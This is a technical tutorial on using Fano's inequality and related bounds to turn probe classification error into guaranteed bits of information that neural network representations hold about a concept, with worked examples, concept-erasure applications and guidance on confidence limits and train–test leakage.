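# Bounding the information a representation holds about a concept from classification error

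## Labels, representations, Bayes error and mutual information

A probe is a classifier trained to predict some property of an input from a neural network's activations. Suppose a probe predicts gender from a language model's activations with 90% accuracy on new examples. An engineer then edits the activations to remove gender, and a second probe trained on the edited activations gets 55%. We want to know how much information about gender the activations carried before and after the edit. Information is measured in bits, so accuracy doesn't give this amount directly, but information theory has inequalities that convert an error rate into a range of bits. Using them requires a few definitions and some care about which classifier's error rate to use.

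### Probes and concept erasure

C is the concept label, the discrete property that the probe predicts, such as gender or profession, and M is the number of values it can take. R is the representation, the vector of activations that the probe gets as input. Ĉ is the probe's prediction, and e is the probe's true error rate, the share of inputs it misclassifies across the whole population rather than in one test set.

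Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes, according to the short history in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). They trained linear classifiers on the activations of two image-recognition networks. Azaria and Mitchell later applied the technique to language models, to predict whether a statement is true. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the usual reading of the results. High accuracy means that the property is decodable from the activations. Low accuracy is ambiguous: the information may be absent, or the probe may not be expressive enough to extract it. (Neither outcome shows that the network itself relies on the property.)

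Concept erasure changes representations so that nobody can predict a chosen concept from them, ideally without damaging anything else. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) sorts existing methods into linear and nonlinear ones. Some linear methods come with proofs, but the proofs cover only linear probes, and a nonlinear probe can often still recover the concept. Nonlinear methods do better in experiments but have weaker guarantees, so it is unclear whether they remove the concept or only make it harder to find.

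The standard check is to train a fresh probe on the erased representations. *MANCE* (2026), another paper on erasure, uses a nonlinear probe and reports the gap between the probe's accuracy and the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent label. After erasing BERT representations of short biographies, Simai and colleagues report gender accuracies of around 56%, which they describe as approximately random chance. On representations from three other language models, they compare methods at accuracies of around 57%, 58% and 63%. With two roughly balanced labels, an accuracy of 56% is compatible with either a hundredth or a tenth of a bit of remaining information.

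### Entropy and mutual information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that the natural way to formalise probing is to estimate the mutual information between the representation and the property, which is a difference between two entropies.

The entropy of the label, H(C) = −Σ P(c) log2 P(c), measures the average uncertainty about C before anyone looks at R. If M labels are equally frequent, the entropy is log2 M bits, which is 1 bit for two labels and would be 4.81 bits for 28 professions. Unequal frequencies lower the entropy.

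Now suppose R takes a particular value r. The probabilities of the labels given that value, P(c|r), form the posterior distribution, and this distribution has an entropy of its own. Averaging that entropy over all values of R, each weighted by how often it occurs, gives the conditional entropy H(C|R). Older papers call it the equivocation. The mutual information is what R has removed:

I(C;R) = H(C) − H(C|R).

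The mutual information between R and C is zero exactly when R and C are independent, and it equals H(C) when R determines the label. After an erasure, it is called residual label information, and Simai and colleagues' definition of perfect erasure requires it to be zero.

A toy case makes the definitions concrete. Real representations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but let R take only three values, and let the label be A or B. The joint probabilities are:

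| | r1 | r2 | r3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = A | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| C = B | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Posterior of A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | |

With two labels every entropy here is a value of the binary entropy function, h(p) = −p log2 p − (1−p) log2(1−p). The label has H(C) = h(0.4) = 0.9710 bits. The three posteriors have entropies h(0.1) = 0.469, h(0.4) = 0.971 and h(0.2) = 0.722, so

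H(C|R) = 0.40 × 0.469 + 0.30 × 0.971 + 0.30 × 0.722 = 0.6955 bits,

and I(C;R) = 0.9710 − 0.6955 = 0.2755 bits. The value r2 contributes nothing to the reduction, since its posterior is the same 60/40 split that held before anyone looked at R.

### The lowest possible error

Someone who knew the posteriors exactly would guess the most probable label at each value of R. This is the maximum a posteriori rule, or MAP rule, and no other rule makes fewer mistakes, as Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, note at the outset. At R = r it is right with probability max P(c|r), the largest of the posterior probabilities. Averaging over R gives the Bayes error:

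e* = 1 − E[max over c of P(c|R)].

In the toy table, the MAP rule guesses A at r1 and r2, and B at r3. It is right with probability 0.36 + 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.78, so e* = 0.22.

Without R, the best strategy is to always predict the most frequent label. This strategy's error, called the majority error, is one minus that label's frequency, here 0.40. The majority error is the proper baseline for a probe, because with a 60/40 split a probe that has learned nothing useful can still reach 60% accuracy. The Bayes error never exceeds the majority error, because a classifier can always ignore R.

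A trained probe is one of many possible classifiers, so e ≥ e*. Equality is rare. The probe may have had too few training examples, a linear form that cannot follow the boundary between the classes, or an optimiser that stopped at a poor solution. Hu and Xing (2013), in *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error*, call any error above the minimum non-Bayesian, and remark that most classification in practice is of this kind. In the toy table, a probe that guesses A at r1 and B at both r2 and r3 has e = 0.04 + 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.28, while the representation still carries 0.2755 bits.

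### The data processing inequality

A probe computes Ĉ from R and from nothing else. Once R is given, then, the prediction adds no further information about the label, and the three variables form what probability theory calls a Markov chain, C → R → Ĉ. The data processing inequality applies to every such chain. It states that processing R cannot increase the information about C:

I(C;Ĉ) ≤ I(C;R).

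The information that R and Ĉ jointly carry about C equals I(C;R) plus whatever Ĉ adds given R, which is zero. It also equals I(C;Ĉ) plus whatever R adds given Ĉ, which cannot be negative. Therefore I(C;R) ≥ I(C;Ĉ).

In the toy case, the MAP prediction merges r1 and r2 because both lead to the guess A. In the resulting two-by-two table of true and predicted labels, the column for Ĉ = A contains 0.54 and 0.16, and the column for Ĉ = B contains 0.06 and 0.24. The same arithmetic as before gives I(C;Ĉ) = 0.2115 bits. Merging loses 0.064 bits of information about C because it hides whether a guess of A is 90% or 60% reliable.

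Even a mediocre probe is useful, because the representation carries at least as much information about the label as the probe's predictions do. Hledík, Sokolowski and Tkačik (2018), in *A Tight Upper Bound on Mutual Information*, describe the same procedure in neuroscience, where the space of possible neural responses is far too large to sample directly. Researchers build a decoder, tabulate true against decoded labels (the confusion matrix), and compute the information in that table. The result is a lower bound on the information in the neural responses, but how far the true value lies above it is unknown.

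The inequality also implies that information about the label can only stay level or fall with depth in a feedforward network, because each layer processes the output of the layer before. Yet linear probes often do best in the middle layers. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, explain that later layers can make the remaining information easier to separate with a linear boundary even while the total shrinks. They tested this on a 24-layer speech model, with the identity of the spoken word as one of the labels. A linear probe's information estimate peaked in the middle layers. The estimates were higher when they used all the remaining layers of the network as the probe and trained those too, so the linear probe had been missing information.

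Pimentel and colleagues argue that a sentence's embeddings are a function of the sentence, so they cannot carry more information about a linguistic label than the sentence itself. If no two sentences share the same embeddings, they carry exactly as much. Mutual information therefore measures what an unlimited decoder could extract, regardless of how difficult the extraction is. This standard is demanding but arguably right for erasure, where the worry is usually about some future probe better than today's.

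### Why the Bayes error does not fix the information

Even if e* were known, it would not determine I(C;R). The error depends only on the largest posterior probability at each value of R, while the entropy depends on the whole posterior. With three labels, the posteriors (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both give an error of 0.5, but their entropies are 1 bit and 1.5 bits.

With two labels the largest probability fixes the other one, so this source of slack disappears at any single value of R. Another remains, because both quantities are averages over R. As the posterior of A moves from 0 to 1, the chance of a mistake rises in a straight line to one half and falls in a straight line again, whereas the entropy follows a curve above it. Two representations can thus have the same average error and different average entropies. Each row below keeps the 60/40 label split and the Bayes error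 of 0.22 from the toy table:

| Representation | Posterior of A (how often it occurs) | Conditional entropy, bits | Mutual information, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally reliable everywhere | 0.78 (68%), 0.22 (32%) | 0.7602 | 0.2108 |
| The toy table | 0.90 (40%), 0.60 (30%), 0.20 (30%) | 0.6955 | 0.2755 |
| Certain or useless | 1 (38%), 0.5 (44%), 0 (18%) | 0.4400 | 0.5310 |

The last representation carries two and a half times as much information as the first, and the best possible probe scores 78% on both.

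Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2021), in *Specialists Outperform Generalists in Ensemble Classification*, call the two extremes generalists, which are equally confident on every input, and specialists, which are certain on some inputs and guess at random on the rest. At 70% accuracy on two balanced labels, a generalist's output carries 0.12 bits about the label and a specialist's carries 0.40. At that same individual accuracy, optimally combining three independent generalists gives 78% accuracy, and combining three independent specialists gives 89%.

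One representation can have a higher classification error than another and still hold more information about the concept. Frénay, Doquire and Verleysen (2013), in *Theoretical and empirical study on the potential inadequacy of mutual information*, construct two diagnostic tests for a disease that half the patients have. The first test is wrong in 26.5% of cases and provides 0.167 bits of information about the disease. The second is wrong in 31.4% of cases but provides 0.217 bits, because one of its two outcomes makes the diagnosis almost certain. Similarly, when two erasure methods are compared, the one that leaves lower probe accuracy may leave more information about the concept.

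The same error can correspond to different amounts of information, so plotting e* against H(C|R) gives a region rather than a curve. Each joint distribution of label and representation corresponds to a point on this plot, and Hu and Xing call a point admissible if at least one joint distribution produces it. To see how much of the region actual problems occupy, Frénay and colleagues generated random two-class problems with two binary features and computed both quantities exactly. Most of the points fell near the edge where the information is lowest for a given error, but the rest were scattered over the whole area between the edges, so the slack is not limited to a few contrived examples.

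Fano's inequality gives that low-information edge, where conditional entropy is the largest possible at a given error and the representation therefore holds the fewest bits. The inequalities of Hellman and Raviv and of Kovalevsky give the opposite edge, where conditional entropy is smallest and the representation holds the most bits. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) proves a straight-line bound, e* ≤ H(C|R)/2. Kovalevsky's bound is made of connected straight segments. It matches this line up to an error of one half and is stricter above that, which can matter only with three or more labels. The top and bottom rows of the table lie exactly on the two edges.

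Feder and Merhav (1994) showed in *Relations between entropy and error probability* that the bounds on both sides are sharp. Narrowing the range therefore requires facts beyond e* and the number of labels, such as the class frequencies or the confusion matrix.

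## Fano's inequality and the lower bound on information that a probe gives

Robert Fano derived the inequality that bears his name in the early 1950s, while teaching a seminar on information theory at MIT. Engineers mostly use it to prove that no decoder can recover a message reliably from a channel that transmits too few bits. It also works in the other direction, which is the useful one for probing: if a probe is right often enough, the representation must carry at least a certain number of bits about the label. That number is

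I(C;R) ≥ H(C) − h(e) − e·log2(M−1).

The formula needs the entropy of the label, the number of classes and the probe's true error rate. (A test set only estimates the error rate, and that uncertainty carries over into the bits.)

### The derivation

Let the error indicator E be 1 when the probe is wrong and 0 when it is right. By the chain rule for entropy, the uncertainty about two variables is the uncertainty about the first plus the uncertainty about the second that remains once we know the first. The proof uses this rule to expand the joint uncertainty about C and E, given the prediction Ĉ, in both orders.

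Taking the label first gives

H(C,E|Ĉ) = H(C|Ĉ) + H(E|C,Ĉ).

Anyone who knows both the label and the prediction knows whether they match, so the last term is zero. Taking the error indicator first gives

H(C,E|Ĉ) = H(E|Ĉ) + H(C|E,Ĉ).

The two right-hand sides are equal, so

H(C|Ĉ) = H(E|Ĉ) + H(C|E,Ĉ).

Everything up to this point is exact. The inequality comes from replacing each of the two terms with its largest possible value. Without the prediction, the uncertainty about E is h(e), and knowing the prediction cannot increase it on average, so H(E|Ĉ) ≤ h(e). As for H(C|E,Ĉ), when the probe is right the label equals the prediction and no uncertainty remains. When the probe is wrong, which happens with probability e, the label is one of the M−1 other classes, and the entropy over M−1 possibilities is at most log2(M−1). Hence

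H(C|Ĉ) ≤ h(e) + e·log2(M−1),

which is Fano's inequality. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it as a pair of questions. Someone who sees the prediction and wants the label can first ask whether the prediction is right, which settles h(e) bits of uncertainty. Only if the answer is no do they have to ask which other label it is.

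Subtracting both sides of Fano's inequality from H(C) gives a lower bound on I(C;Ĉ), the information the predictions hold about the concept. By the data processing inequality, this is also a lower bound on I(C;R), the information the representation holds about the concept.

With two classes, log2(M−1) is zero, so the bound for the MAP rule in the previous section's toy table is 0.9710 − h(0.22) = 0.2108 bits. The representation carries 0.2755 bits.

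### Any probe gives a valid bound

The bound holds regardless of how the probe makes its predictions, even if the probe is linear, badly trained or deliberately crude. A less accurate probe usually gives a weaker bound, because h(e) + e·log2(M−1) grows with the error until the error reaches 1 − 1/M, the error rate of blind guessing among M balanced classes. A negative bound is uninformative, because mutual information is never negative.

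Fano's inequality can also be applied to a predictor that is less accurate than the MAP rule. *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies when the class of an image becomes fixed during generation. The experiment it analyses adds noise to an image, has the model remove it and checks whether the class has stayed the same. In the idealised version, the resulting class is a random draw from the posterior distribution given the noisy image, not the MAP rule's guess. The paper applies Fano's inequality to how often the classes before and after agree. In the toy table, drawing from the posterior would be wrong 31.2% of the time, against 22% for the MAP rule, so the bound would fall from 0.2108 to 0.0755 bits but still be correct.

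The one condition on the probe is that it must get its information about the label from R alone. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on language models that update their own weights, meets this condition when testing how many facts the weights have absorbed. Given a subject's name, the decoder has to predict an attribute. It may use the weights and the public list of names, but never the text that contains the facts. If a probe receives the original words along with the activations, its accuracy bounds the information in the two combined, all of which might come from the words.

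Training accuracy also breaks the condition, because the probe's parameters store information about the training labels. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) bounds this effect for balanced binary labels. If the representation carries no information about N such labels, the predictions can carry no more information about them than the probe's parameters can hold. With 1,000 bits of effective capacity and 100,000 training examples, this bound limits training accuracy to about 56%. A probe with many more parameters, or with far fewer examples, could score much higher on its training set even if the representation carried no information about the labels.

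### The relative-entropy form

Fano's inequality can also be written as a comparison between the probe and blind guessing. The binary relative entropy

D(a‖b) = a·log2(a/b) + (1−a)·log2((1−a)/(1−b))

measures how far an event with probability a departs from one with probability b. It is zero when a = b and grows as they move apart. Sason and Verdú use the identity

log2 M − D(e‖1−1/M) = h(e) + e·log2(M−1),

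whose right-hand side is the expression in Fano's inequality. For balanced classes, where H(C) = log2 M, the lower bound is therefore simply D(e‖1−1/M).

This form has a proof of its own. Mutual information is the relative entropy between two joint distributions of label and prediction: the actual one, and the one that would hold if the two were independent but kept their frequencies. Now discard everything about each pair except whether label and prediction match. Discarding detail can never make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the relative entropy can only fall. What is left is a comparison of two error rates, the actual e and the rate e0 of an independent guesser who uses each label as often as the probe does:

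I(C;Ĉ) ≥ D(e‖e0), where e0 = 1 − Σ P(C=c)·P(Ĉ=c).

Sakai (2018), in *Fano-Type Inequalities Based on General Conditional Information Measures over Countably Infinite Alphabets*, attributes this bound to Han and Verdú. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2018), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, derive a family of similar inequalities using the same reduction to a single yes-or-no event, and credit Han and Verdú with using this reduction in 1994.

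Han and Verdú, in *Generalizing the Fano Inequality*, wanted to drop a restriction. The usual relative-entropy version, with log2 M in it, requires either the labels or the predictions to be equally frequent. If the labels are balanced, e0 equals 1 − 1/M however lopsided the predictions are, and the bound coincides with Fano's. If neither is balanced, the two bounds differ, and either can be the larger. Here they are for the two probes from the toy case, the MAP rule and the poorer probe that guesses A only at r1:

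| Probe | Error | Fano bound, bits | Han–Verdú bound, bits | Information in the predictions, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP rule | 0.22 | 0.2108 | 0.1797 | 0.2115 |
| Poorer probe | 0.28 | 0.1155 | 0.1711 | 0.2008 |

Both bounds are valid, so one can compute both and keep the larger. The Han–Verdú bound requires the frequencies of the predictions as well as those of the labels, but any evaluation script can compute them.

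We can still compute a version of this bound from a paper that reports only an error rate and the class frequencies. An independent guesser cannot beat the majority error, so e0 is at least that large. If the probe does beat the majority error, replacing e0 with it cannot increase the relative entropy. For the MAP rule in the toy case, the bound is then D(0.22‖0.40) = 0.105 bits. This is half of what Fano's inequality gives, but it is positive whenever the probe beats the majority baseline, for any number of classes. Ho and Verdú give a sharper bound for known class frequencies.

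### Two shortcuts that go wrong

Textbooks often replace h(e) with its maximum of 1 bit and M−1 with M. For balanced classes this gives

I(C;R) ≥ (1−e)·log2 M − 1.

The simplification is harmless in its usual setting, where the number of classes is very large and the aim is a rough limit on what any decoder can do. But for a concept with two classes, such as gender, the right-hand side is 1 − e − 1 = −e, which is never positive. Scarlett and Cevher call the simplified bound meaningless in this case and recommend keeping h(e). Only the simplified version fails for two classes, but Gerchinovitz and colleagues report that statisticians had come to regard Fano's inequality itself as useless for two hypotheses and turned to another inequality instead.

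In privacy research, *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) uses Fano's inequality to limit how well an attacker can guess a sensitive attribute from a trained model. There, the information available to the attacker is known and the error has to be found. The full inequality has no closed-form solution for the error, and the paper describes an earlier closed-form bound as "too loose for practical purposes", so it solves the inequality numerically. In probing, we know the error and want the information, which we can calculate directly from the full inequality without simplifying it.

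The second shortcut, multiplying accuracy by the entropy of the label, errs in the opposite direction. With two balanced labels and 90% accuracy, it gives 0.9 bits, but a representation can support that accuracy with only 0.531 bits. *In-Cell Learning* uses this multiplication to count absorbed facts, and its appendix corrects an earlier version that had described the resulting figure as a Fano lower bound.

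### Two balanced labels, and accuracies close to chance

For two equally frequent labels, the bound reduces to 1 − h(e). At 10% error, h(0.1) is 0.469, so the bound is 0.531 bits. At 45% error, h(0.45) is 0.9928, so the bound is 0.007 bits. The last column of the table below approximates the bound using d = ½ − e, the amount by which the probe's accuracy exceeds one half.

| Probe error | Fano bound, bits | 2.885·d², bits |
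|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.919 | 0.693 |
| 5% | 0.714 | 0.584 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 0.462 |
| 20% | 0.278 | 0.260 |
| 30% | 0.119 | 0.115 |
| 40% | 0.0290 | 0.0289 |
| 45% | 0.0072 | 0.0072 |
| 49% | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

Binary entropy has its peak at one half and is flat there, so a small step away from chance changes it very little. Expanding it around that point gives

1 − h(½ − d) = (1/ln 2)·(2d² + (4/3)d⁴ + …),

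and 2/ln 2 is 2.885. All the omitted terms are positive, so 2.885·d² is a valid lower bound at every error rate, and near chance it is also an accurate one. It is a case of Pinsker's inequality, a general relation between relative entropy and differences in probability.

Halving a probe's small advantage over chance therefore divides the guaranteed information by about four. If the labels are balanced, an accuracy of 56%, like those reported after erasing gender from BERT's representations, guarantees at least about 0.010 bits, and 63% guarantees at least about 0.049. A gap of seven percentage points between two erasure methods can thus mean a nearly fivefold difference in the lower bound.

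Gerchinovitz and colleagues also give a refinement of Pinsker's inequality that applies to more classes. With M balanced classes, where M is at least eight, the information in bits is at least log2 M times the square of the probe's accuracy minus 1/M, that is, log2 M × (accuracy − 1/M)². This is useful for a quick check, but the full formula takes one more line of code and always gives a bound at least as high.

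### Where the slack comes from

The derivation discards information in exactly two places, and each has a condition under which nothing is lost. H(E|Ĉ) equals h(e) only if the probe is equally reliable whichever label it predicts. The remaining uncertainty equals e·log2(M−1) only if, whenever the probe is wrong, all the other labels are equally likely to be the true one. With balanced classes, both conditions hold for the symmetric channel, which transmits the correct label with probability 1 − e and otherwise outputs one of the other labels uniformly at random.

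Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, write the discarded amounts out explicitly. In the present notation, and with H(C) in place of the log M that they use for equally frequent labels, their decomposition is

I(C;Ĉ) = [H(C) − h(e) − e·log2(M−1)] + [h(e) − H(E|Ĉ)] + e·[log2(M−1) − H(C|Ĉ,E=1)].

The first bracket is the Fano bound. The second is the gain from knowing that some predictions are more reliable than others, and the final term is the gain from knowing which labels the probe confuses with which. Neither gain can be negative, and both are zero for the symmetric channel, so the bound is sharp.

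In the toy case, the poorer probe is wrong in 10% of cases when it guesses A and in 40% when it guesses B. The Fano bound uses only the average error, 28%, and comes to 0.1155 bits. The uneven reliability adds 0.0853 bits. The term for confusions is zero because, with two classes, a mistake leaves only one possible label. The predictions therefore carry 0.2008 bits in total. The representation R has another 0.0747 bits, which the decomposition doesn't include because the probe lost them in reducing R to a single guess.

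Reporting a confidence with each guess lets the probe recover some of that last loss. Meyen and colleagues prove that for two balanced labels, the guess and confidence together carry information equal to the average of 1 − h(c), where c is the probability that the guess is right. This is why their specialists carry more information than generalists of the same accuracy.

The term for confusions appears only with three or more classes, where it can be large. Suppose a probe for three balanced classes is wrong 30% of the time. The Fano bound is 1.585 − 0.881 − 0.300 = 0.404 bits. If the probe always confuses a class with one particular neighbour, so that the true label can be inferred from any prediction known to be wrong, the predictions carry 0.704 bits.

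*GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2024) measures a closely related quantity on a language model's answers to a test of recognising mental states from people's eyes. The study computes the information in the full table of true and chosen answers, then recomputes it after spreading the errors for each true state evenly over the wrong options. The difference is the information that comes from the pattern of mistakes. It does not match the decomposition term exactly, because the study evens out the errors for each true state, while Karim and colleagues condition on each prediction.

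*Estimating mutual information in high dimensions via classification error* (2016) warns that the Fano bound may be "a vast underestimate", and that with k classes it can never exceed log k. This cap is a problem in that paper because the classes are a small sample of stimuli, while the goal is to estimate the information that neural responses carry about all possible stimuli. It is not a problem in probing, because I(C;R) itself cannot exceed H(C), which is at most log k. The bound can still underestimate I(C;R), and the possible gap grows with the number of classes.

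### An application to a language model that misreports a value

Karim and colleagues used the bound to study why language models fail to repeat a value stated in the prompt. Their prompts assigned a word to one key and a competing word to another, then asked for the first key's word. They inserted filler text that repeatedly used the competing word between the assignments and the question. The answer was always one of about 50 words, each equally likely to be correct.

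With 256 tokens of filler, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-3B ranked the correct word highest among the 50 candidates in 25.5% of 800 trials, compared with 2% expected by chance. By the Fano bound with M = 50 and e = 0.745, the model's choice carried at least 0.64 of the 5.64 bits needed to identify the answer. The simplified textbook formula gives 0.44 bits. In another set of 800 trials with the same filler length and style, the model scored 15.8%, for which the full formula gives only 0.29 bits.

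The researchers then trained a linear probe on the activations of the model's final layer. In trials where the model had named a wrong candidate, the probe recovered the correct word 73.9% of the time. The same formula converts this accuracy into 2.32 nats, or 3.35 bits. They call this figure a proxy and do not claim that it is a bound.

Their caution is justified. For H(C) in the formula, they used log M, which is correct for the full set of trials because they chose the answers uniformly. It may not be correct for the error trials. If the model is biased toward certain words, it will succeed more often when one of them is the answer, so those words will be rarer among its failures. The answers on the error trials then have less than 5.64 bits of entropy, and the result is too high by the difference. If, in an extreme case, the failures involved only half of the words, equally often, the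 entropy would be one bit lower and the 3.35 bits would become 2.35. Scoring the probe on all held-out trials would avoid the problem.

Comparing the two figures also doesn't prove the paper's claim that the activations contain information not used in the output. The 0.45 nats are only a lower bound on the information in the output, which might contain much more. Proving a gap requires a lower bound for the activations and an upper bound for the output, on the same trials. The probe's success on trials where the model failed is good evidence that the correct word was still decodable, but the number of unused bits is much less certain.

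### High error does not imply low information

The Fano lower bound on information gets smaller as the error rises, but the true value can be large even when the bound is small. Karim and colleagues state the bound and then remark that "high error implies low used information", which does not follow.

With M balanced classes in a fixed order, a predictor could always output the label after the correct one, returning to the first after the last. It would be wrong every time, but the correct label would always be the one before its output, so the predictions would carry all log2 M bits. For 50 classes, that is 5.64 bits. The Fano bound at 100% error is log2 50 − log2 49 = 0.03 bits, and the decomposition's confusion term accounts for the remaining 5.61.

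A predictor that picks one of the 49 wrong labels at random also has an error of 100%, but its output only rules out one label, which gives 0.03 bits. Qwen's failures may well be closer to this case. At 512 tokens of filler, its candidate accuracy was zero, and most of its errors were wrong candidates. If the competing word gives no information about the correct one except that they differ, then a model that always repeats the competing word uses almost no information about the answer. But that conclusion depends on how the researchers built the prompts, and the error rate alone does not support it.

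With two classes, the ambiguity at 100% error disappears. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019) notes that a classifier that always outputs the opposite of a binary attribute contains perfect information about it. The Fano bound gives the same result, since 1 − h(e) is the same at e and 1 − e. With three or more classes, fewer mistakes can even mean less information. If the predictor that always outputs the next of three labels starts giving the correct label half of the time, at random, its error falls from 100% to 50%, and its information falls from 1.585 bits to 0.585. *Information-Theoretic Measures for Objective Evaluation of Classifications* (2011) proves more generally that information measures need not rise with the number of correct classifications.

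Fano's inequality implies that low information forces high error. Karim and colleagues state it in this direction later in their discussion. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) uses the same direction to argue that a model answering a question in one pass must make errors if its output carries too little information about the answer.

The always-wrong predictor is artificial, but an erasure experiment could produce something like it. Suppose an edit to the activations moves each profession's cluster to where another profession's cluster used to be. A probe trained before the edit would be wrong almost every time, even though the activations would still identify the profession perfectly. A new probe trained on the edited activations would learn the new positions and recover the labels.

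## Measuring the probe's error and carrying its uncertainty into bits

The Fano bound takes the probe's true error rate e, which nobody can observe. A test set gives only a count, k errors on n examples, and k/n may lie below e by luck. Since the bound falls as the error rises, an error rate that is too low overstates the information. The remedy is to replace e with an upper confidence limit, written e⁺ here, which is at least as large as e in 95% of repeated experiments. The procedure has five steps:

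1. Split the examples into training, validation and test sets, keeping near-duplicates and examples from the same source in the same set.
2. Train the candidate probes on the training set and choose one on the validation set.
3. Score the chosen probe once on the test set and count its errors.
4. Compute the one-sided limit e⁺ from that count.
5. If e⁺ is below 1 − 1/M, report H(C) − h(e⁺) − e⁺·log2(M−1), or zero if this is negative. Otherwise report zero.

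The condition in the last step matters because the bound falls as the error increases to 1 − 1/M, then rises again. Suppose a useless probe makes 50 errors on 100 balanced binary items. One common upper limit for its true error is 62%, for which the formula would give 0.044 bits. But the count is also compatible with a true error of 50%, where the bound is zero bits.

### From an error count to a limit

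If the probe is fixed and the test examples are independent, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson limit is the largest error rate at which k or fewer errors would still have a probability of at least 5%. Statistical software computes it as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k+1 and n−k. Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit that needs only a calculator:

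e⁺ = k/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where δ is the accepted risk of failure, here 0.05. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, derives both and shows that the Hoeffding limit is never the smaller of the two.

A probe with 55% accuracy on 2,000 balanced binary test items makes 900 errors. The Hoeffding margin is √(2.996/4,000) = 0.027, so e⁺ is 47.7%, which corresponds to 52.3% accuracy. Using e⁺ instead of the measured 45% error lowers the bound from 0.0072 bits to 0.0015. The first two rows of the table compare this case with one that has ten times as many items, and the other rows show lower error rates.

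| Test errors | Bound from k/n, bits | Hoeffding limit | Bound, bits | Clopper–Pearson limit | Bound, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 of 2,000 | 0.0072 | 47.7% | 0.0015 | 46.9% | 0.0028 |
| 9,000 of 20,000 | 0.0072 | 45.9% | 0.0049 | 45.6% | 0.0056 |
| 200 of 2,000 | 0.531 | 12.7% | 0.450 | 11.2% | 0.495 |
| 0 of 2,000 | 1.000 | 2.7% | 0.819 | 0.15% | 0.984 |

Near chance, the bound scales with the square of the probe's advantage, so at 55% accuracy, subtracting a margin of under three points removes four fifths of it. At that accuracy, the Hoeffding limit excludes chance only with more than about 600 test items, while the exact Clopper–Pearson limit needs just under 300. There is little reason to use Hoeffding when a computer is available to calculate the exact limit. In Langford's example of 38 errors on 100 items, the Hoeffding limit on the error rate is just over 50%, which guarantees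 no information about balanced binary labels, whereas the Clopper–Pearson limit is 47%, which guarantees about 0.003 bits.

Langford also warns against the usual practice of adding two standard errors to the observed error rate. If the probe makes no test errors, the estimated standard error is zero, so this method gives an upper bound of zero error however few examples were tested. Cross-validation intervals, which are usually based on the spread of scores between folds, are worse. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) tested the usual 95% interval on 2,047 tabular datasets and found that it contained the target value only 55% of the time.

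### Keeping sources apart

Leakage between training and test data can matter far more than the choice of limit. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, trained a linear probe to tell which of two replies a person preferred. The paper's first version turned each pair into two rows, a difference vector and its negative, and split the data by row. Many test rows were therefore negatives of training rows, and the probe scored 84.5%. Splitting by pair and no longer truncating long conversations reduced the score to 61.5%, which lowers the Fano bound from 0.38 to 0.04 bits.

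Leakage can also push a probe below chance. A second probe in the same work judged each reply separately. Most test replies had a partner in the training set with the same conversation and the opposite label, so the probe tended to give the partner's label and scored 21.75%. The two-class formula is symmetric around one half, so it would convert this artefact into 0.24 bits. When the split kept pairs together, accuracy was 54.9%, or 0.007 bits. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) reports the same problem, with a probe that scored 24.4% when the split separated matched examples and 56% when it kept them together.

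Duplicates aren't always visible in the text. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) attributes near-perfect scores on deliberately uninformative controls to short, templated responses whose averaged activations were identical or nearly identical. For demographic concepts, duplicates usually come from templates and counterfactual pairs (the same sentence with "man" and "woman"). *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) keeps each template context and each pair entirely on one side of the split. Kirin recommends counting the units that cross the split to confirm there are none.

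Using grouped splits sometimes makes little difference. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), grouped and ordinary splits gave AUROCs within 0.003 of each other for all five models. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

Shared sources also matter within the test set, because both limits assume independent examples. Langford calls this the only assumption that nobody can verify. Suppose the 2,000 test items are four paraphrases of each of 500 sentences. Hoeffding's inequality still works if we average the errors within each sentence and set n to 500, but the margin doubles to 5.5 percentage points. The upper limit on the error of a probe with 55% accuracy is then above one half, so the lower bound on information falls from 0.0015 bits to zero.

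### Reporting the best of many probes

A researcher who trains a probe on each of 25 layers and reports the best test score has used the test set to choose the layer. If all 25 probes were independent and no more accurate than chance, the expected best score on 2,000 items would still be about 52.2%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted risk by the number of probes, so that all 25 limits hold together with 95% confidence. It doesn't require the probes to be independent. Here δ becomes 0.002, and the Hoeffding margin grows from 2.7 to 3.9 points. If the best layer scored 55%, its bound is 0.0003 bits (0.0009 with Clopper–Pearson). The margin grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of probes, but with about 1,100 probes it would reach 5 points, and the Hoeffding bound for a 55% score would fall to zero.

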